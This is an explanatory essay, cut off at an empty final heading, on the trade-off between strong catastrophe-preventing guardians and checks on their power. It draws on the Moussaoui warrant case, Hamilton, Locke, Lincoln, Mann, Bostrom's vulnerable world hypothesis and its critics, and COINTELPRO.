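# Can a Guardian Weak Enough to Be Checked Be Strong Enough to Prevent Catastrophe?

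## The dilemma and the terms it is stated in

Societies rely on police, intelligence services and armies to stop mass violence, and on courts, legislatures, elections and the press to keep those bodies from misusing their power. Political writers have argued for more than three centuries about how far a society can restrict these bodies before they can no longer protect it. The argument has become more pressing because some technologies may let a handful of people kill on a scale that once took an army. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, for instance, is that at some level of technology civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

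A guardian is an institution, such as a police force, a state or a global body, with the power to detect and stop acts that would cause catastrophe. A check is any arrangement that lets someone outside the guardian refuse, reverse, expose or punish what it does. A guardian seems to work best when it acts fast, in secret and from one centre, but this also makes it hard to check.

### The Moussaoui case

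On 15 August 2001 a manager at a flight school near Minneapolis called the FBI about a student, Zacarias Moussaoui. Moussaoui was training on a Boeing 747-400 simulator, had no pilot's licence, had paid more than $8,000 in cash and said he wanted only to learn how to take off and land. The next day immigration agents working with the FBI arrested him for overstaying his permitted visit. They held his bags and laptop, but he refused to let anyone search them, so the agents needed a warrant.

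The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reconstructed what followed in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004). The agents could seek a criminal search warrant from an ordinary court by showing probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Or they could seek an intelligence warrant from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which handles national security cases, by showing probable cause that Moussaoui was an agent of a foreign power, a term that covers terrorist groups. FBI officials believed that a failed attempt to get a criminal warrant would make a later intelligence request look like a pretext, so Minneapolis tried the intelligence route first. French authorities reported that Moussaoui had recruited a fighter for the Chechen rebels. Headquarters replied that nobody had presented the rebels to the court as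 a foreign power before and that building such a case would take months.

According to his own notes, the Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters on 27 August that he wanted to keep Moussaoui from crashing an airplane into the World Trade Center, and the headquarters official replied, "You have a guy interested in this type of aircraft. That is it." The official did not remember hearing the remark about the World Trade Center. The FBI had not asked a judge for a warrant. Headquarters and its lawyers had relied on their own predictions of what the court, and the Justice Department lawyers who took applications to it, would accept. The FBI was arranging to deport Moussaoui to France, where the authorities could search the laptop, when the hijackers struck on 11 September. A court granted the criminal warrant that day.

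The evidence is too weak to conclude that nearly three thousand people died because of the warrant requirement. The search found no plans or names that tied Moussaoui directly to the hijackers, although investigators later traced some of what they found and used it to indict him. The Inspector General thought that probable cause "was not clear" under the practices of the time, and that headquarters had been "unduly conservative". After headquarters gave up on the intelligence warrant, the worry about pretext no longer applied, but nobody went back to the criminal warrant.

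Earlier errors had contributed to this caution. In September 2000 Justice Department lawyers told the intelligence court about errors in some 75 applications. After more errors came to light in 2001, the court barred one FBI supervisor from appearing before it, and the department widened a disciplinary inquiry. In June 2001 the headquarters official who would later handle the Moussaoui request warned a Minneapolis agent that "a few folks" were "looking for scalps these days". The Inspector General believed that this atmosphere made agents wary of unusual cases. The FBI's past carelessness had helped to make the check stricter, and had also led the FBI to think the check was stricter than it was.

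### Two ways to fail

A guardian can fail to stop a catastrophe because it misses the signs or lacks the means or permission to act. It can also use its power in ways that harm the people it exists to protect, whether through malice, ambition or carelessness.

The same court provides a small example of the second failure. Starting in October 2016, it approved several FBI requests to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Inspector General later found "serious performance failures", including significant mistakes and omissions in what the FBI had told the court. The FBI had sought and received permission in advance, but on the basis of a faulty account. A judge who hears only from the applicant can spot a weak argument, but will rarely notice that the applicant has left out a fact.

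Measures against one failure can cause the other. After the attacks, Congress relaxed the rule that had kept Minneapolis agents from consulting local prosecutors. Foreign intelligence now had to be only "a significant purpose" of a warrant, rather than the purpose. This made a repeat of August 2001 less likely, but it also let the government use intelligence warrants for more purposes. Everyone sees a successful attack, while a person under secret surveillance may never learn of it, so public pressure after a disaster tends to favor a stronger guardian.

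### Speed, secrecy and a single centre

The classic defence of a power that acts alone is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70* (1788), one of the newspaper essays that urged Americans to adopt their constitution. Hamilton argued for a single president over an executive council because "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" mark the conduct of one man far more than that of any larger number. According to Bunk, a website on American history, John Yoo, a lawyer in the George W. Bush administration, quoted the line in a 2001 memo to argue that a president can weigh threats and mobilize resources faster than any other branch.

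Speed matters because of warning time, the interval between the first sign that could justify action and the point after which nobody can stop the harm. In Moussaoui's case, the flight school called 27 days before the attacks. The agents could not know how long they had before an attack, but they knew they had to act before his deportation, which they expected within seven to ten days. British officials took three weeks to answer an urgent request for information about him. Getting each person's consent uses up some of the warning time, so a guardian in a hurry will first want to drop the need for permission.

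Secrecy helps because plotters who know that agents are watching can scatter, wait or destroy evidence. The Minneapolis case agent feared this when Moussaoui's companion got out on bail. But voters and reporters cannot object to surveillance they don't know about, and neither can the target, who would otherwise have the strongest motive to contest it in court.

The argument for a single centre is that evidence arrives in fragments. In August 2001 the French knew about the Chechen recruit, and the British had reports that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda camp in Afghanistan. The FBI's Phoenix office had written a memo about suspicious flight students, but the headquarters lawyer who assessed the case on 27 August had not seen it. One office with all of this evidence would have had a far better application to make. It would also have had no rival agency able to refuse it. The Moussaoui case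 also complicates the argument for centralizing, because the FBI already had a centre, its headquarters, which made the mistake. Headquarters told Minneapolis to send its questions for the CIA through headquarters. It then sent other agencies a summary that left out the field office's view that Moussaoui had been preparing to seize an airliner.

Hamilton denied that concentrating power puts it beyond control. He argued that a council tends "to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility", because each member blames the others and the public cannot tell whom to censure or punish. The Moussaoui file supports his argument. The case agent recalled that a headquarters chief had forbidden a criminal investigation, the chief denied it, and another headquarters official said that pursuing the criminal warrant had been up to Minneapolis. Hamilton added that a small group can also conspire, and is then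 more dangerous than any one of its members. But his remedy of putting one person in charge depends on the people watching that person closely, and he had just listed secrecy among the merits of a single executive. Secrecy and close public scrutiny may be compatible for an elected president whose decisions soon become public, but they are much less so for a secret service.

### Capacity and discretion

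Calling a guardian weak can mean that it lacks capacity or that it lacks discretion. Capacity is what the guardian is able to do, such as how much it can see and how fast it can intervene. Discretion is how much it may decide without anyone else's consent. In August 2001 the FBI had the capacity to read Moussaoui's laptop, which sat in a government office in Minnesota, but it lacked the discretion to do so. In the case of the al Qaeda camp, the FBI lacked capacity, since it did not know about the camp even though no rule stopped it from knowing.

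The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, made a similar distinction for whole states. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state elite can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Mann's example of a ruler with much of the first and little of the second is the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head". Her despotic power is total, but anyone out of her sight is fairly safe. Most emperors were in the same position. Mann called modern democracies "despotically weak" but "infrastructurally strong". They tax income at source, store masses of information about everyone and can enforce their will almost anywhere within the day, yet their leaders cannot kill or expropriate opponents without what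 everyone would recognize as a coup.

Mann combined the two dimensions into four types of state. Feudal states are low on both. Imperial states such as Rome have great despotic power and little reach. Modern democracies, which he called bureaucratic, have great reach and little despotic power. Authoritarian states are high on both, and Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close. Mann thought these two had probably given up some reach in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. If that is right, discretion does not simply add to capacity and may reduce it. But Mann made the point in passing and without figures, and mobilizing a willing population is a different task from finding a few people hiding in it.

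Much of the dispute over strong guardians depends on whether "strong" means having more capacity or more discretion. A guardian gains capacity by hiring analysts or linking databases, and it gains discretion when its agents may search without a warrant. Someone who thinks checked institutions are enough can accept much more capacity while refusing more discretion, because a guardian may need to see more and move faster without needing to be exempt from oversight.

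The two kinds of power are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Mann expected that a state with more infrastructural power would make more binding rules, and so would be more likely to gain despotic power over individuals and perhaps over marginal groups. He wrote that democracies are feeble against dominant groups but strong against individuals. A guardian against catastrophe would watch individuals and small groups, so this caveat matters more for it than for states in general.

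### Kinds of check

Checks differ in who holds them and when they operate. Ex ante authorization is permission the guardian must obtain before it acts. Ex post accountability is review, disclosure, compensation or punishment afterwards. A third kind of check, easily overlooked, operates while the guardian is acting. In an earlier Minneapolis case, for example, a headquarters official told the Inspector General that FBI and Justice Department officials had jointly decided to shut down surveillance already under way because the investigation was turning criminal.

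| Holder | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Warrants | Renewal of an order; release of an unlawfully held prisoner | Trial of officials; barring an official from the court |
| Legislatures | Statutes that grant or withhold a power | Hearings; cutting off money | Ratifying or repudiating what the executive did |
| Rival agencies | Government lawyers who decline to take an application to court | Halting an operation | An inspector general's review |
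| The public | Elections | Exposure in the press; refusal to cooperate | Censure; removal from office; in the last resort, revolt |

The best-known argument about holders is in *The Federalist 51* (1788), by Publius, the pen name Hamilton shared with James Madison and John Jay. Publius argues that a government of men over men must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged "to controul itself". Dependence on the people is the main control, but experience had shown that it was not enough, so Publius also wanted "auxiliary precautions": separate departments and two levels of government, each with the means and the personal motive to resist the others. The officials of one department should have as little say as possible in appointing those of another and should not depend on them for their pay. By that standard, an inspector general who works inside the department under review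 is a fairly weak check, even if the reports are candid.

A century earlier, John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) had defended a power with almost no check beforehand. Locke called it prerogative, "nothing but the power of doing public good without a rule". He argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every emergency, and that an assembly is "too numerous, and so too slow" to deal with one. For example, a strict reading of the law would forbid anyone to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. The people check this power afterwards. They tolerate it while rulers use it for the common good, and limit it by law where rulers have abused it.

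Locke saw two dangers in a ruler's discretion, which he called prerogative. The first is that good rulers stretch it with everyone's approval, and bad successors then cite the precedent. This is why he repeated the saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty. The second is that when a ruler and the people disagree about whether prerogative has been used well, there is "no judge on earth" between them. The people can only "appeal to heaven", meaning resist, and Locke expected them to do so only when a majority had felt the harm and grown tired of it. A guardian whose abuses are secret or affect only a few people is therefore unlikely to provoke resistance.

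Abraham Lincoln faced the problem as president. Fort Sumter fell to secessionist forces on 13 April 1861, and Congress did not meet until 4 July. In the meantime, he called up 75,000 militia, blockaded southern ports, enlarged the army and navy, and authorized his commanding general to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge examine his detention. In his *July 4th Message to Congress* (1861), he asked whether a government must always be "too strong for the liberties of its own people" or too weak to survive. The political scientist Barry Weingast later recast the question around property, which a state can seize if it is strong enough to protect it.

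Lincoln claimed that he had broken no law. The Constitution permits the suspension of habeas corpus in a rebellion but does not specify who may order it. Lincoln could not believe that its framers wanted every danger to "run its course" until Congress could assemble, especially when the rebels meant to prevent it from assembling. But he admitted taking some of the military measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify them. By July, Congress could not have undone the arrests or the blockade by refusing to ratify them. However, Lincoln was also asking for at least 400,000 men and $400 million, which Congress had to approve in advance.

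## The vulnerable world hypothesis as an argument for strong surveillance

Lincoln faced an enemy with armies and territory, but the best-known modern argument for a strong guardian starts from a threat that could come from one person working at home. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things, and Bostrom thought humanity had avoided a black ball mainly through luck.

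### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a civilization that has moved far enough away from what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the condition of the present world, and it has three features:

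- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
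- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than a billion people today and, as a share of the population, over twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance and world government, and he thought a catastrophe well short of extinction would do so.

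Bostrom considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because people could change the default condition in time.

Bostrom described four types of vulnerability. The argument for surveillance rests mainly on Type-1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very likely devastate civilization with it. The other types involve governments with an incentive to strike first, millions of people each doing slight damage, and unforeseen accidents. Watching citizens does little to stop a government that wants to strike first. Bostrom thought it might even make war worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

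### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom's thought experiment supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

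In this version of history, Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. If he asks colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, few will listen, and if he tells them why, he spreads the idea. Suppose he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics. The government closes university departments without explanation, and the physicists who lost their jobs try to guess why. Some guess correctly and tell their friends. Scientists abroad make the same discovery on their own.

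After a few cities are destroyed, governments have the support to try confiscating bomb materials, but people hide batteries, and broken glass is everywhere. In the scenario Bostrom called optimistic, people leave the cities and give up glass and electricity, and governments enforce the ban with paid informants, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

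The danger in this story comes from the number of bombers, since one alone could not devastate civilization. Bostrom found it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Among eight billion people that is more than 8,000, and civilization could not survive if each of them destroyed a city. The fewer people who can use a weapon, the more harm each use must do to create the same vulnerability. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but if the same five could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, one success would devastate civilization.

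### Reaching surveillance by elimination

Bostrom considered four ways to protect a vulnerable world: stopping technological development, changing people's motives, policing far more effectively, and governing globally. He rejected the first two as general solutions, along with several narrower measures.

A complete halt to technological development would require almost everyone in the world to stop inventing, and Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He did support avoiding particular lines of research, such as laser methods for enriching uranium, and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. But these measures only delay the danger, which does not help if no defence is ever found.

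Secrecy fails for the reasons that defeated Szilard, and also because, if many people could each decide to publish, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as the group grows. Governments can restrict access to plutonium, but not to glass, metal and batteries. Deterrence does not work on people who are willing to be caught or killed. More caution and risk assessment help only if they lead to some other measure. Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly every dangerous person alive, since a single person using some weapons is enough to cause a catastrophe.

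The remaining options are policing that can stop any individual or small group "with extremely high reliability", and global governance that can hold states to agreements. Some black balls would require both. If one release of a germ could kill billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would put everyone at risk. Bostrom compared such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

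This argument depends heavily on the word "general". Bostrom rejected each alternative because some possible technology would defeat it, but some technologies would defeat surveillance too. He claimed only that a state making full use of existing tools could plausibly handle "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 cases. The advantage of watching everyone is that the guardian can start before it knows which technology will be dangerous, whereas a ban or licence has to apply to a specific technology. People who worry mostly about a few known dangers, such as engineered pathogens, have less reason to want that advantage. Bostrom thought it might be prudent to begin with narrower steps, such as background checks on laboratory staff.

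### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software identifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them.

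The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name intentionally. In his notes, he also sketched milder versions. In one, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear tags. In another, the system sends an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens and passes it to the authorities if at least ten think it needs investigating.

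He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is hypothetical, and he did not estimate the actual cost of the tags, computing and officers. He thought that at this price the system would plausibly pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime and the need for courts and prisons.

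Part of his forecast, that surveillance would become cheap and convenient, has held up well. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argued that the technology for observing people on an industrial scale already exists and is widely used. In a scenario set in an American city, he described federal agencies legally buying bulk data and using it to connect anonymous social media accounts to real names. Such surveillance shows who people are and whom they know, which is useful against protesters, but it doesn't show what someone is assembling in a kitchen, as the tags would need to.

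The Panopticon would give the guardian much more capacity but not necessarily more discretion, since the freedom officers could still answer to courts and legislatures. However, it would remove the requirement to show a judge grounds before a search, which the agents in Minneapolis had to meet before they could open Moussaoui's laptop. With freedom tags, the guardian would search everyone first and find its grounds that way. A judge could still decide whether to release a name or approve an arrest, but only after the search.

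### The limits of the claim

Bostrom called his conclusion a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. It supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority very strongly condemns, so it gives no reason to pursue dissidents or petty criminals. He said little about the difficulties and almost nothing about the possible downsides, which he considered well known, and he did not say whether the reasons in favor outweigh those against. After he gave a TED talk in April 2019, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell covered it under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. He told the paper that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

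These limits would be hard to keep in practice, because a tag that can recognize bomb-making can also recognize a banned meeting. The argument also does not require a legitimate guardian. Bostrom wrote that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would suffice.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post on an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) objected that someone who searches for unnoticed benefits of stronger governance should search just as hard for unnoticed harms. He also cited the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme but unlikely scenarios can support more governance or less, and may be very hard to weigh against each other. This is a good reason to distrust a confident conclusion in either direction. It does not show that the present level of surveillance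 is the safe choice, since keeping it is also a bet on which scenarios will happen.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but finds it "not at all clear" that the benefits of Bostrom's remedy would outweigh its drawbacks. He suspects there are other solutions, though he does not say which is most promising.

### Whether a black ball exists

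Nielsen named the rival view the friendly world hypothesis. In his rough version, people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He believed this for most of his life, and he thinks many technology enthusiasts assume it without argument.

Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern every technology that anyone might ever invent. Even if someone tried to refute the friendly world hypothesis by building a cheap device that killed everyone, that would not prove the disaster had been nearly inevitable. So people rely on intuitions from their own training. Nielsen suspects that physicists and chemists, who have often seen simple rules produce huge and unexpected effects, find black balls easier to believe in than economists do.

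The best evidence that black balls could exist is that experts have been badly surprised before. Admiral William Leahy, the American chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and considered himself an expert in explosives, yet he was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also worked out that energy accounts for little of the cost of a nuclear weapon, since the same amount of energy as a one-kiloton explosion costs around $50,000 as electricity at wholesale prices. Nuclear weapons remain hard to build mainly because nobody knows an easy way to make the fissile material.

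One counterargument is that if matter could easily be made to destroy the world, nature would have done it by accident long ago. Nielsen replied that accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagined a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would find the idea absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, anyone could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. He had not done the detailed calculations for this planet. Examples like this show only that an unsuspected black ball is possible, whereas Bostrom's hypothesis requires that one be very likely.

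Hanson asked for data, because he had yet to see a data series showing that guns, bombs, germs and hacking are letting smaller groups do more damage, as people often warn. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams.

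*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues the opposite, that technology is increasing the destructive power of individuals faster than the defences of states. Its example is a student with a cluster of AI chips and a $200 order of DNA. But it offers no data series either, so Hanson's request is still unmet. The lack of a trend is a good reply to anyone who thinks the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, because a black ball could arrive as a sudden jump, as the atomic bomb did.

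A different objection is that the urn is a poor model of invention. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, complained that it treats discovery as essentially random, so that a black ball always comes as a surprise. A good mechanic knows which of a car's thousands of parts matter and which tend to fail. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in the same way, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom had already granted that real discoveries give some clues in advance. He had also warned that risk assessment can create danger by spreading harmful information, and a map of the easiest ways to kill millions would be very dangerous.

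Experts can also misjudge a technology they are already using. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) opens with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. Still, the essay supports part of Ćirković's view. Nielsen wrote that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, so the ideas and institutions that guide research affect how vulnerable the world is (the passage appears in *which future nielsen best insights*, a reader's notes on the essay). If he is right, continued research does not have to end in a black ball, contrary to what Bostrom's image of the urn suggests.

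In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, online by February 2026, Bostrom said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from a possible stage at which they could destroy civilization. He was less sure about information systems such as social media, because their damage might take a long time to show. For Type-1 threats, the question is therefore whether to build the surveillance before a black ball appears. Bostrom argues against waiting because there might be only hours or days of warning.

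### The size of the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom based the figure of one in a million on reasoning about how much people vary, not on a count. He argued that for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, a small fraction of people will choose it, and more will do so once someone has set an example. He pointed to hackers who shut down city services for ransom, and to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al Qaeda, both of which tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

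But the motives he listed for destroying a city include extortion and revenge as well as nihilism and delusion. An extortionist usually wants to live to collect the money, so the threat of punishment may deter him. Fewer people cannot be deterred at all, and only some of them would be competent enough to use a weapon that takes any skill. Their small number matters a great deal if the weapon takes a team a year to make, but little if it really is as simple as glass, metal and a battery.

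Ćirković argued that governments can shrink or enlarge the residual, the people who would destroy civilization. He proposed that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of them. If so, strong surveillance that drifts toward totalitarianism would create more of them, which would then seem to justify more surveillance. He recommended opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalizing their followers and victims. He named his idea after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. His main illustration is therefore fictional, and he did not estimate how many people real regimes have radicalized this way.

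Bostrom argued that even halving the residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain by several factors of ten. If a new technology let an average person kill a million people, he thought it roughly as likely that it would let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone.

Suppose that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning six orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing attackers is a drop of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it reduces the chance of devastation by 0.3/6, or 5 percentage points. If the scale spans three orders of magnitude, the reduction is 10 points.

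The same calculation weakens Ćirković's warning about surveillance, since doubling the residual would add only about as much risk as halving it removes. A tenfold change would shift the risk much more, by 17 to 33 points, but he gave no evidence that surveillance or deradicalization could have so large an effect. Bostrom did allow one exception. While a weapon still requires expert knowledge and a particular kind of laboratory, carefully screening the people who work there could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years.

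### Whether defence can keep up

A vulnerability can be temporary. In Bostrom's account, the danger from easy nukes ends if people find an affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage from the explosions, or if the bombs become impossible to make. The argument for lasting surveillance therefore depends on destructive technology staying ahead of defence. Bostrom thought this might be true of nuclear weapons, against which there may never be a good defence. It is less clear for germs, which air filters, vaccines and early detection of outbreaks might contain.

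People live with fire, for example, although anyone can buy matches. In a passage quoted by the blogger nescio13 in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (2026), Nielsen pointed out that societies control fire through building materials, surveillance and institutions, including an expensive fire code that many people dislike, and have not tried to make matches safe. Such defences need far less surveillance than freedom tags, but societies took a long time to develop them.

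Nielsen took his online textbook on neural networks offline in November 2026, saying he no longer wanted to train people for work that he believes endangers humanity. In the reasoning that nescio13 quoted, he wrote that defence "is often much harder than offence" and worried that AI could speed up technology a hundredfold while social defences developed at their old pace. He asked readers to imagine that the atomic bomb, biological weapons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the other technological problems of the twentieth century had all arrived in 1901, with an equally difficult set in 1902 and another in 1903.

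nescio13 replied that countries did deal with several of these problems at the same time, in spite of their political differences. But the reply gives part of the credit to a few imperial superpowers that could tell others what to do, which is close to the strong global authority Bostrom had in mind. It also depends on there being enough time to build new institutions. If slow institutions are the main problem, strong surveillance might be necessary only until they catch up, though a government that had built such a system might not give it up.

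### Whether surveillance would catch the act

Bostrom wrote that whether an attack can be intercepted depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether watchers can tell them apart from behavior that should stay legal. The preparations in his own example would be hard to tell apart, because people handle glass, metal and batteries every day. More information also does not guarantee better judgement, as FBI headquarters showed in the Moussaoui case.

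AEI argued that mass surveillance had failed to prevent terrorist attacks "from Boston to Paris" and that societies should invest in resilience and early warning instead. This evidence is selective because it leaves out any attacks that surveillance stopped. Also, none of the programs came close to watching everyone all the time.

But the guardian in Bostrom's argument also has to do far better than ordinary counterterrorism. Suppose that 8,000 people each try to destroy a city. If the guardian stops 99 per cent of them, 80 cities are still destroyed. Now suppose that a single success would devastate civilization. If each attempt independently has a 99.99 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all 8,000 fail is about 45 per cent (0.9999^8,000). For that chance to reach 99 per cent, the guardian could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

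Such a sensitive system would also produce false alarms. With one plotter per million people, a system that caught every plotter but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would flag 100 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thought that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Before any attack, few people would accept this. They might accept the same number of false alarms if each one led only to questioning by a freedom officer, but questioning alone may not stop a real plotter in time.

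## The risk that the guardian itself becomes the catastrophe

Even an honest guardian would question or lock up some innocent people by mistake, and a dishonest or frightened one could use the same cameras and police to harm them on purpose. Critics of surveillance usually raise this danger to defend privacy and free speech. It matters just as much to someone who cares only about keeping people alive and would give up both to prevent a billion deaths, because governments have killed far more people than terrorists have.

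The writer Maxwell Tabarrok made this argument in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom's paper. By his figures, the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population, and the Soviet Union and Communist China probably killed more than 100 million people between them. Historians dispute such totals, partly because they disagree about how many famine deaths to blame on the government. None of these regimes killed 15 per cent of the world's people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but each ruled only part of the world.

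### Use against opponents and widening of purpose

A guardian has to decide who is dangerous, and it can easily come to see its critics that way. The best-documented American case is COINTELPRO, a group of secret FBI programs that ran from 1956 to 1971. The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, called it "a sophisticated vigilante operation". The committee found that agents had sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and stirred up quarrels between rival groups, some of them violent. In 1964 the FBI mailed Martin Luther King a tape from its hidden microphones, with a note that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

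The FBI reasoned that it could prevent violence by stopping dangerous groups from growing. It started with the Communist Party, which had real ties to Moscow, and over the next twelve years added the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalists and the student left. Klan members had committed murders, but many of the other targets were peaceful. Investigators looking for a hidden threat can treat a lack of evidence as a reason to keep looking. In a separate inquiry, the FBI investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organization, for more than 25 years, even though a report in the first year had found that the organization tended to avoid Communist activity.

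The FBI ended COINTELPRO after burglars stole files from one of its offices and sent them to newspapers, and Congress later investigated. The program did not turn the United States into a tyranny, but exposing and investigating it depended on a press and a legislature that the FBI did not control, and an unchecked guardian might control both.

Newer systems apply the same preventive logic to whole populations. In Xinjiang, China, a police platform combines data from cameras, wifi and checkpoints to flag people as risky before they have done anything. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a 2025 survey by Barez, Friend and colleagues, reports that the government has used it to suppress dissent. The survey also describes cases in democracies, where legislators learned of some secret scoring systems, including a Dutch one for detecting welfare fraud, only through leaks. Police in London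 used live facial recognition at protests, and courts reviewed such deployments months later. American federal agencies used facial recognition from military suppliers without proper authorization. The data-buying agencies in Ball's 2026 scenario would extend this kind of surveillance further.

Barez and colleagues gathered examples of failed oversight and did not count successes, such as the Dutch court ruling that stopped a welfare fraud detection system in 2020, so their survey cannot show how common abuse is. They took no position on whether AI is a central cause of the international drift toward authoritarian rule. Still, automation may weaken one old limit on abuse. The FBI needed agents to write each letter and follow each target, and any of them could refuse or talk to a reporter. Software that picks the targets reduces the number of people who have to cooperate, although somebody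 still has to make the arrests.

### Capture by one faction

Other people can seize control of a guardian that starts with good intentions. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, as Bostrom mentioned in a note. They had seized the few devices that leaders used to control the arsenal, without having built it or won an election. The coup collapsed within days.

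Bostrom accepted that a world government would have a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or an interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Tabarrok argued that capture is the normal condition of governments. Most states spend heavily on farm and fuel subsidies that benefit a few people at the expense of everyone else. A group that controlled a world government could let billions die and still benefit.

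Farm subsidies are weak evidence for that last claim. They show that governments give in to lobbies, not that they would tolerate mass death. Even a corrupt ruling group would want to stop a germ that could kill its own members, but they might protect only themselves, for example by keeping a scarce vaccine for themselves.

### Losing the rivals and exits

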